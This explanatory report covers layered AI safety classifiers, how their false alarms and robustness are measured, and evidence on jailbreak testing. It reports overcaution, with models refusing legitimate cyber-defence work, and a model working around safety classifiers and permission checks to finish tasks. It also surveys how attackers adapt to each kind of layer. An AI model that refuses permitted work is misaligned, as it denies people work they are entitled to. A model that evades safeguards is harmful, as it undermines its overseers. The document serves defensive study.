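Another simple rule is to act if either layer raises an alarm. This catches everything that at least one layer catches, but it also produces the false alarms of both. If each layer flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, together they flag up to 0.1%. That rate could be too high for refusals, but in a first layer it only adds a little computation, so the rule is better suited to escalation than to the final decision.

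### Which saving belongs to which system

Cunningham and colleagues have published two sets of results for this work. In the abstract on the poster page of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they report a 5.4-fold cost reduction and a 0.036% refusal rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, and present probes as a further line of research. In the full preprint and the abstract in the conference proceedings, they report a 40-fold reduction and a 0.05% refusal rate for the later system, in which a probe screens the traffic.

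| System | Cost, with the older classifiers as 100 | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Both reductions are relative to the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reductions are about 3.6-fold and 29-fold.

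Much of the saving also came from changes other than the cascade. An updated second-layer classifier, run more efficiently, reduced compute by a factor of 3 on its own. Adding the first text classifier reduced it by a further factor of 1.8, and replacing that classifier with a probe gave the remaining factor of 8. The simple formula for compute predicts a factor of 2.3 rather than 1.8 for adding the text classifier. The formula uses the same compute figure for every exchange, so it would underestimate the total if the escalated exchanges were longer than average.

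The refusal rate rose from 36 to 50 per 100,000 when the probe was introduced. The probe may not have caused the increase, because the two systems guarded different Claude models. The researchers also measured the earlier rates in the first week after deployment, but the last one over a month in which the system didn't act on its decisions. Still, the figures give no reason to think that the probe reduced refusals. It clearly reduced running costs, and the system withstood attempts to break it at least as well as its predecessors.

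Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in Sharma and colleagues' sample. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of those classifiers. Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That percentage is relative to the cost of running the guarded model, so the same second-layer classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller model. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the cost of the older safeguards.

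### Arrangements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

| Arrangement | What selects exchanges | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 | Probe | Trained text classifier, together with the probe's verdict |
| Google, cascade tested on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe, which also settles clear cases | Prompted language model in uncertain cases |
| OpenAI, misuse monitor of GPT-6 Astra | Topic classifiers, some of which read activations | Reasoning model that applies a list of threats |

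Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a system modelled on the one Cunningham and colleagues tested. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across all cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is almost exactly as capable as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A first layer that uses little compute can therefore still be part of a very strict system. Anthropic expects these safeguards to trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5 because it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

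Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe passes every prompt that scores below the lower one and flags every prompt that scores above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to a prompted language model. The upper threshold probably saves little computing in a real service, where very few prompts are harmful. It mainly helps by preventing the language model from passing prompts that the probe scores highly, for example the known jailbreaks that Flash missed more often than the probe did.

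Sending 8% of prompts to Flash, the language model used as the second layer, gave a lower combined error than either layer achieved alone. Sending more prompts than the best setting made the results worse. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no benefit at any level of spending. Most of the margins of error overlap, though, so the ranking is uncertain.

Kramár and colleagues also found that the cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The one-fiftieth figure probably reflects a setting that escalated fewer prompts, or prompts that were shorter than average. Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini, but that doesn't establish that it combines them with a language model in the same way.

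OpenAI uses several monitors with GPT-6 Astra, one of which checks all conversations for misuse. In this monitor, fast classifiers first determine whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some read activations, and others are updated versions of the topic classifiers from earlier models. If any classifier flags the content, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard determines which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. Escalating when any classifier flags the content is the either-layer rule, used where a false alarm only uses extra computation.

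A first layer that selects by topic escalates many harmless exchanges, including ordinary biology homework, but it doesn't have to detect bad intentions, which are easier to hide than the subject of a request. Cunningham and colleagues contrast topic selection with their own first layer, which looks for jailbreak attempts. The probe on Fable 5.1 seems closer to OpenAI's approach, since it escalates traffic related to cybersecurity in general.

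For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds the activation classifiers that can pause a response and escalate worrying conversations to the same reasoning model. A false alarm therefore delays the response even if the reasoning model clears the conversation. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI introduced these activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The company changed several safeguards at once, so the figure doesn't isolate the classifiers' contribution. "Potentially harmful" activity can also include legitimate work, and OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

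A separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, such as deleting data that the user didn't ask it to delete. It reads the conversation and Astra's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside Astra's work and doesn't hold up each action.

A cascade can still use a lot of compute if its later layers have a lot to process. In OpenAI's monitoring of its internal workloads, the later layers examine tool use, reasoning and the full sequence of an agent's activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used by the monitored workloads.

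### Dividing the work between signals and content

The systems deployed at Anthropic and OpenAI use measurements of the model's activations to help select exchanges, then judge the content of those exchanges to help decide what happens to them. A builder with access to activations can therefore use both approaches in one service, and run the language model that judges content only on the few exchanges that justify the expense.

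These systems offer little support for a cascade that starts with an anomaly detector, because their first layers were trained to recognise harms or topics that people had defined in advance. If an anomaly detector missed plainly worded requests and escalated only 40% of harmful exchanges, the cascade could catch at most 40%, however good the second layer was. Running the detector alongside a probe and escalating whatever either flags would be safer. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary traffic, this adds at most one percentage point to the share of that traffic escalated, and the second layer can clear exchanges that are merely unusual.

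A company without access to activations has to use a first layer that works on text. A cascade can still save money, but it will save much only if the first classifier is very small. If that classifier costs a tenth as much as the second layer and escalates 10% of inputs, the cascade would cost 0.2 times as much as running the second layer on everything, which is twice the cost of the same cascade with a probe as its first layer.

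## Measuring how much legitimate work is blocked

A second layer can clear many of the first layer's false alarms, but the remaining refusal rate is an average across all users. Suppose a service handles a million harmless exchanges and wrongly blocks 500 of them, a rate of 0.05%. If 1,000 of the million come from malware analysts, and 300 of the 500 blocked exchanges are theirs, the analysts have 30% of their requests blocked, compared with 0.02% for everyone else. The average would be the same if the blocks were spread evenly across all users.

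Sharma and colleagues' classifiers produced a milder version of this in conversations about chemistry, where refusals rose about nine times as much as they did on average. A builder therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each of the groups most likely to trigger the layer, using a large enough sample of each. If a layer blocks none of seven harmless requests from toxicologists, its true false-alarm rate for them could be as high as 35%. With 300 requests and no blocks, the builder can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

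### Matched pairs

The hardest harmless requests to classify are usually those on the same subject as harmful ones. A builder can test them with matched pairs, each made up of a harmful and a legitimate request on one topic, in a similar form. For example:

- Harmful: write an email that poses as a supplier and persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice.
- Legitimate: write a notice that teaches accountants to recognise emails from people posing as suppliers with false invoices.

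A layer that has only learned to recognise invoice fraud as a topic will give both requests a high score.

The label should depend on the action the user asks for rather than on the vocabulary. Schwarz counts a request as harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable or carry out harm. Asking to translate, moderate or analyse dangerous material doesn't by itself make a request harmful. Reviewers label a request "uncertain" if they can't determine the action, the target or the likely effect.

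Matched pairs also reveal a problem that a ranking can hide. Suppose a layer gives two pairs these scores:

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | 6 | 4 |
| Malware | 10 | 8 |

The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, so the pair ranking is perfect. But a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about invoices also blocks the legitimate one about malware. The AUROC, which compares every harmful request with every legitimate one, is 0.75. Since a service normally applies one threshold to all topics, the builder should report how many harmful and legitimate requests score above it.

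### Five probes on 450 pairs

Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested probes on five open models in this way. The preprint covers 450 pairs of requests in four sets, and its main results come from a set of 70 pairs. A language model drafted the 140 requests in that set, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, at first without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

Each probe learned from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, another public collection. Let *z* be a vector that records the highest value each activation number reaches at any token of a request. The score is

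*s = v · z*

where *v* is the average *z* of the harmful requests minus the average *z* of the harmless ones, scaled to length 1. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests exceeded it, then applied the probe and threshold to the pairs without changing either.

The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 in a broad test that used the remaining AdvBench requests as harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 safe prompts as harmless ones. It was much lower on the 70 pairs.

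| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Legitimate partners blocked, of 70 | XSTest safe prompts blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

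The thresholds caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests paired with them. The Llama probe blocked 139 of the 140 requests, so here it was almost equivalent to blocking everything. The same probe raised no false alarms on XSTest, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

A better threshold would have helped only partly. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. More flexible classifiers trained on the same 200 examples mostly produced fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests. They blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. On the other 380 pairs, the original probes blocked 47% to 100% of the legitimate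 requests.

### What the failure shows about activations

Schwarz's controls suggest that the probes' drop in performance on the 70 pairs is more likely due to the training data than to a failure of activations to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate work. Two classifiers that used only words or short letter sequences, trained on the same 200 examples, had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 in the broad test. On the 70 pairs these fell to 0.535 and 0.567, a bigger drop than any of the probes had. If the harmful examples are about crime and the harmless ones are mostly about other things, a classifier can do very well by learning the topic.

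Schwarz then trained new classifiers on matched pairs for three of the models and tested them on pairs they hadn't been trained on, where their AUROCs were 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. The activations of these models therefore contained information that separated the two kinds of request.

It is less clear whether the activations contained more information than the text. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs reached 0.908 to 0.955 on the same 70 pairs, and a separate analysis found no clear gain from activations over text features. Some of the recovered distinction may come from the drafting model's wording habits. Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol check the pairs, and its answers matched 94% of the labels, but it rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of its readings. Loose matching generally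 makes pairs easier to separate, so it probably doesn't explain why the original probes failed, but it could make the retrained classifiers look better than they are.

Builders can also improve a probe without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted some probes to about 3,000 other labelled requests in 43 categories and set their thresholds using a held-out part of the same collection. These probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other sets, they blocked fewer legitimate requests, 5% to 14%, but caught 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. These probes also read the activations differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

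Schwarz's original probes were much simpler than those that Anthropic and Google have described, and the pairs were synthetic requests in English, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a deployed probe blocks legitimate work. It is still a good reason to include legitimate requests on dangerous subjects in the training data, as the harmless half of Sharma and colleagues' constitution was meant to do. Even a probe that separated every pair would have learned only what a request asks for, because the labels don't cover cases where two people send the same words for different reasons.

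### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest was very easy for Schwarz's probes, but it can still help check whether a probe detects more than vocabulary. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a program) with killing a person. In Tsatsos's October 2026 comparison, each test used a group of alarming words that were not in the classifiers' training data. The best text-only classifier, which counted short letter sequences, had an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93.

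The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound dangerous but come from different writers. After training on XSTest, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, and the text classifier scored 0.640. The weakest probe, on Llama, was only slightly better than the text classifier.

Tsatsos also included 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions in this test, which makes the effect of averaging easy to see. The probes flagged at most 3% of these instructions, far below the 29% to 42% for harmless OR-Bench prompts. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless traffic resembles those OR-Bench prompts, and a probe flags 35% of that traffic and nothing else. Its average false-alarm rate is then 0.35%. (The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, so a few of these false alarms may be labelling errors.)

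A threshold can also be too high for new material. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Schwarz's thresholds were too low for new material. A builder therefore can't assume that unfamiliar prompts will produce only extra false alarms.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Synthetic tests can't show how often real work is blocked. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) came closer by using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers treated every prompt as legitimate because the competition authorises the work. They measured refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024. They tested the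 models' own refusals, not a separate safety layer, so the figures can't be used as a layer's false-alarm rate. The figures do show which kinds of defensive work are easily mistaken for attacks.

The models refused 291 of the prompts (12.2%). Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied widely by task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
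| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the prompts by keyword rather than writing each one with and without the alarming words. Some of the difference could therefore come from the tasks themselves.

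The words also account for only a small part of the refusals. For the two rates to average 12.2%, about 5% of the prompts must have contained such words. That is roughly 120 prompts, which produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Consistent with this, the study found that a classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUROC 0.572), while one that used embeddings of the whole prompt reached 0.827. Removing a list of forbidden words from a model's training would probably have prevented few of the refusals.

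The students' explanations did not reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or said the user was on the defending "blue team", compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote these prompts without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the keyword comparison because the tasks stayed the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, where false claims are common. Models refused half of the prompts that contained both a claim and an attack word, but the other rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

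The refusal count also includes answers that were merely evasive or too general to act on, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals. Because the data contain no requests from attackers, they can't show how much harmful help the models would have given if they had refused less. A builder could use matched pairs based on these tasks to measure both the legitimate work blocked and the harmful help given.

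### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

A separate layer caused the blocks that users of Claude Fable 5 reported in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that the model rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to get a weaker model. He suspected that the classifier relied on keywords, but called the strictness understandable. Сизов (2026) reports both complaints in the Ukrainian-language article *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*.

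Other users' requests were further from any plausible danger. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes two bug reports, one about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!" and one about editing a security architect's résumé. The greeting may not have been the cause, since a coding tool may add its own instructions to a session. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked how cancer misinformation spreads online, and the service switched to Opus 4.8.

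Anthropic didn't dispute that such things happened. It said in its 30 June statement that it had expected the large safety margin to frustrate users, and had accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. Someone at an AI security startup, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, agreed that it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the safeguards later.

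The complaints and the reply can both be true, but neither establishes how much work the classifiers blocked. People who had no trouble had little reason to post about it, so complaints show where a classifier fails but not how often. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is an average, which can hide a badly affected group. The benign tier that Anthropic published names specific activities, such as debugging and incident response, so the company could fairly easily report a false-alarm rate for each. Those rates would show whether Palmiotti's experience was typical.

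For other requests, people disagree about whether a block is a mistake. The Amazon researchers treated the prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards as a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of their findings and considered the prompts support for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If the researchers are right, the classifier missed an attack, but if Moussouris is right, it correctly let a defender through, and the classifier that Anthropic later trained to stop the technique blocks legitimate work. A builder has to decide whether such requests are legitimate before calculating how often a classifier misses attacks or blocks legitimate work.

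A false alarm can also do more damage during a cyberattack than during a homework exercise, but a provider's average counts both the same. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), the model refused, and the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, which delayed the response. Most companies couldn't have made that switch during an attack. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often models refuse them and to have a fallback ready.

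### Verified access

Matched pairs can test a layer only when the two requests are worded differently. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws may come from its owner or from someone planning a break-in. Neither the text nor the activations can verify the missing information, which Schwarz calls *C*. Campbell therefore wants the system to receive authorisation as a separate signal rather than as part of the prompt.

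AI companies have started to collect some of this information through identity checks. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and those it approves face fewer restrictions when they use Claude for cybersecurity. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic also has Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations.

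The earlier example of 95 defenders and five attackers who send the same question about a malicious program shows the benefit most clearly. Suppose a verification programme approves 80 of the defenders and, by mistake, one attacker, and the service answers only approved users.

| Group | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, answered | 80 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Not approved, blocked | 15 | 4 | 21% |

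In this invented example, the service now stops four of the five attackers and blocks 16% of the defenders. No classifier could achieve this from the question alone. Instead of blocking everyone in the second group, the service could set a different threshold for each group, because the same score corresponds to a different probability of harm in each.

The 15 defenders without approval bear much of the burden. They might be students, hobbyists or employees of a small charity with no security department to vouch for them, and some may not want to send identity documents to an AI company. Approval also takes time, so it does little for someone who has just discovered a break-in and has never applied. Automated defenders could benefit from approval more than most, because an agent may be unable to rephrase a blocked request and could leave a system exposed without reporting the failure. Verifying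 the agent's account would cover every request it makes.

Companies and governments can also use identity records to exclude people. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. With nationality records, Anthropic might have kept the models available to Americans, but foreign defenders would still have lost access.

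Verifying a person doesn't by itself authorise a task. A licensed tester may have permission to attack one company's network but not another's, and anyone who steals the tester's account inherits its privileges. Schwarz recommends that a low probe score shouldn't switch off access controls and that a high score alone shouldn't override trusted evidence of authorisation, but doesn't test such a system in the preprint. A builder who adds verification can measure its effect by sending the same legitimate requests from approved and unapproved accounts. The builder should also record how many legitimate applicants the programme rejects and how long the others wait, because a false-alarm rate calculated only on approved users omits people who were rejected or are still waiting.

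## Testing against attackers who adapt

Identity checks keep some attackers out, but anyone who gets an account can try again after a safety layer blocks a request. They may change the wording, reorder the questions or switch accounts until something works. Recorded attacks don't change in response to the layer, so a test built from them can't measure how well the layer stops attackers who adapt.

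The difference can be large. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on publicly known jailbreaks and on attacks that a language model had newly disguised.

| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with 10-token windows | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.7% | 20.7% |

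A builder who had only known jailbreaks to test on would have overestimated every detector's performance and wrongly expected both attention probes to beat Flash on new attacks.

### Why old attacks overstate robustness

Builders often use recorded attacks to train a layer or set its threshold, which partly explains a high detection rate on similar attacks.

An average detection rate can also hide an attack method that always works. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of attacks from ten methods, and the layer stops every attack from nine of them and none from the tenth. Its detection rate is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth method has no reason to use the others. If that method becomes widely known, the detection rate on real attacks could fall towards zero even if the layer doesn't change.

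Persistence matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a layer may block the same request for the same reason every time. The service may also ban the account long before the 300th attempt. Still, a 1% miss rate offers much less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to.

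Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking language model up to ten turns per request and told it whether each earlier attempt had got past the monitor and produced a harmful answer. Across 100 requests, this worked less well than ten fresh attempts without feedback. They therefore used single attempts for their main results, so the miss rates in the table don't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. A human expert might also use feedback better than their model did. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the model's instructions raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

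### What a sound test specifies

A test result means little unless the builder states what the attackers knew. Users of a public chatbot can see its answers and perhaps a notice that a classifier has intervened. Someone who has read the policy also knows roughly what the classifier is meant to block. An attacker with a copy of the model and the safety layer can calculate the layer's score for any prompt without sending it to the service. The layer's resistance to chatbot users is therefore no evidence that it would resist an attacker who has a copy.

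The builder also has to report how much effort the attackers could spend, because "no jailbreak found" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. The attackers' hours, queries, accounts, money, automated tools and skill all matter.

Testers need a consistent definition of a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, language models wrote a checklist of important details based on answers from a model without safeguards. A response counted as a success if it satisfied at least half as many checklist items as the unprotected model's answer. The researchers classified an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

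Automated graders make mistakes that an automated attacker can exploit. In early runs, Kramár and colleagues counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve began producing prompts that crashed the servers. They fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three judge models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote.

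To succeed, an attack must also extract a useful answer, but disguising a request can confuse the guarded model as well as the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four answer choices each, using two attacks of the kind that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. The researchers worry about this variation because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

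A disguise may also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, in which case the layer is right to let it through. To exclude these cases, Kramár and colleagues had a version of Gemini without safety training answer the original request. They counted an attack as successful only if the protected model's response was at least as harmful as that answer.

Finally, a test has to hold the false-alarm rate constant or report it. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried missed only 3.9% of the disguised attacks, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with the older pair, they held the refusal rate on ordinary conversations at 0.1% for both.

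### How many vulnerabilities Anthropic's testers found

Cunningham and colleagues published results in January 2026 for four systems that outside testers had attacked in a bounty programme. Rewards increased with the number of questions an attack got answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000. The table adds 95% confidence intervals to the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
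|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For the oldest system, an observed count of 13 is compatible with an expected count between 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing those limits by 695 gives the interval for the rate per thousand queries. The other intervals are wider relative to their rates because their counts are smaller.

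All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the systems directly. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in the oldest system and the exchange classifier combined. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, two or fewer of those 15 would have been in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence that the final system is better than the exchange classifier is weaker still. If its true rate had been the same as the exchange classifier's, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time.

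Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that favourable to the newer systems about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that the newer systems are more robust than the oldest, but they don't establish an order among the newer three.

Even this calculation probably understates the uncertainty. Queries aren't independent, because a tester who is close to a break will send many similar ones. The researchers also changed the programme before testing the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading checklists, raised the maximum reward and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The checklists probably made testers more effective. But testers no longer had to use up credits, which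 may have led them to send more queries per discovery and so lowered the measured rate. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers think this had little effect on the comparison between the oldest system and the exchange classifier.

The time testers need to find a successful attack is another measure of robustness. Four attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. No attack in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

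According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's clean record within the programme therefore reflects only what the participants could do. The final system's record there was equally clean, but that doesn't show it would resist those experts.

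### Tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic used an automated attacker to test the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1. The attacker, a language model without refusal training, filled the role of a human tester and could call the protected model up to 400 times. It was notified when the safeguards blocked a request and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task had a concrete goal in an isolated computer environment, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved it. This avoided much of the uncertainty of grading text, but would be hard to do in biology, where the final steps happen in a laboratory.

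Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It retested the older models because it had changed the tasks and improved cheating detection since its previous tests. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test had a 400-call limit, so it doesn't show what more calls could achieve.

The testers at Trajectory Labs, who split tasks into permitted pieces, sent more than 6,500 requests over 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If finding one took 25 hours on average, and the chance of finding one stayed constant over time, they would still have found none in 74 hours about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a weakness that takes a few hours to find, but weak evidence against one that takes 50 hours.

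The guarded model can also bypass its own safeguards. In internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Tests of an agent's safeguards should include this behaviour, because the agent may try to get past a block even when the user has no harmful intent.

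### Findings of the UK AI Security Institute

Developers choose the conditions for their own tests, so results from outside testers are a useful check. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a team that tries to break the safeguards of leading models. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

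Some systems have nevertheless become much harder to break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

A determined attacker can still spend several hours on a jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours. The team members were specialists with their own tools, so an ordinary user would probably need much longer. However, once specialists have built an automated method,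 each further attack may need little human work.

Protection also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the leader of the institute's team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes improvements in protection to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. A model that strongly resists biological misuse may therefore be less protected against fraud, and a new model won't necessarily be more robust than its predecessor.

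An average across subjects hides these differences. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than the overall figures suggested. The categories include more than the cyber and biology harms that Anthropic's strictest classifiers target, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily mean that one of those classifiers failed.

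### How attackers adapt to each kind of layer

An attacker's best response depends on what the layer observes.

| Layer | What an attacker tries to do | What the attacker needs | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Disguise the meaning of the text | A disguise that the guarded model understands and the classifier doesn't | Judging prompt and response together; training on varied disguises |
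| Probe | Find a prompt that the model answers but the probe scores as harmless | Many attempts, or a copy of the model and probe | Keeping the probe's weights and scores secret; retraining it |
| Anomaly detector | Make harmful activity look ordinary | Knowledge of normal use | A narrow service with little variation in normal use |
| Monitor that compares accounts | Spread the activity out or break the links between accounts | Accounts, time and a plan for dividing the work | Identity checks; longer records |

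Text classifiers are vulnerable to disguised wording, especially if the guarded model is more capable than the classifier and can understand a disguise that the classifier can't. The disguise often makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker, as the drop in GPQA scores shows.
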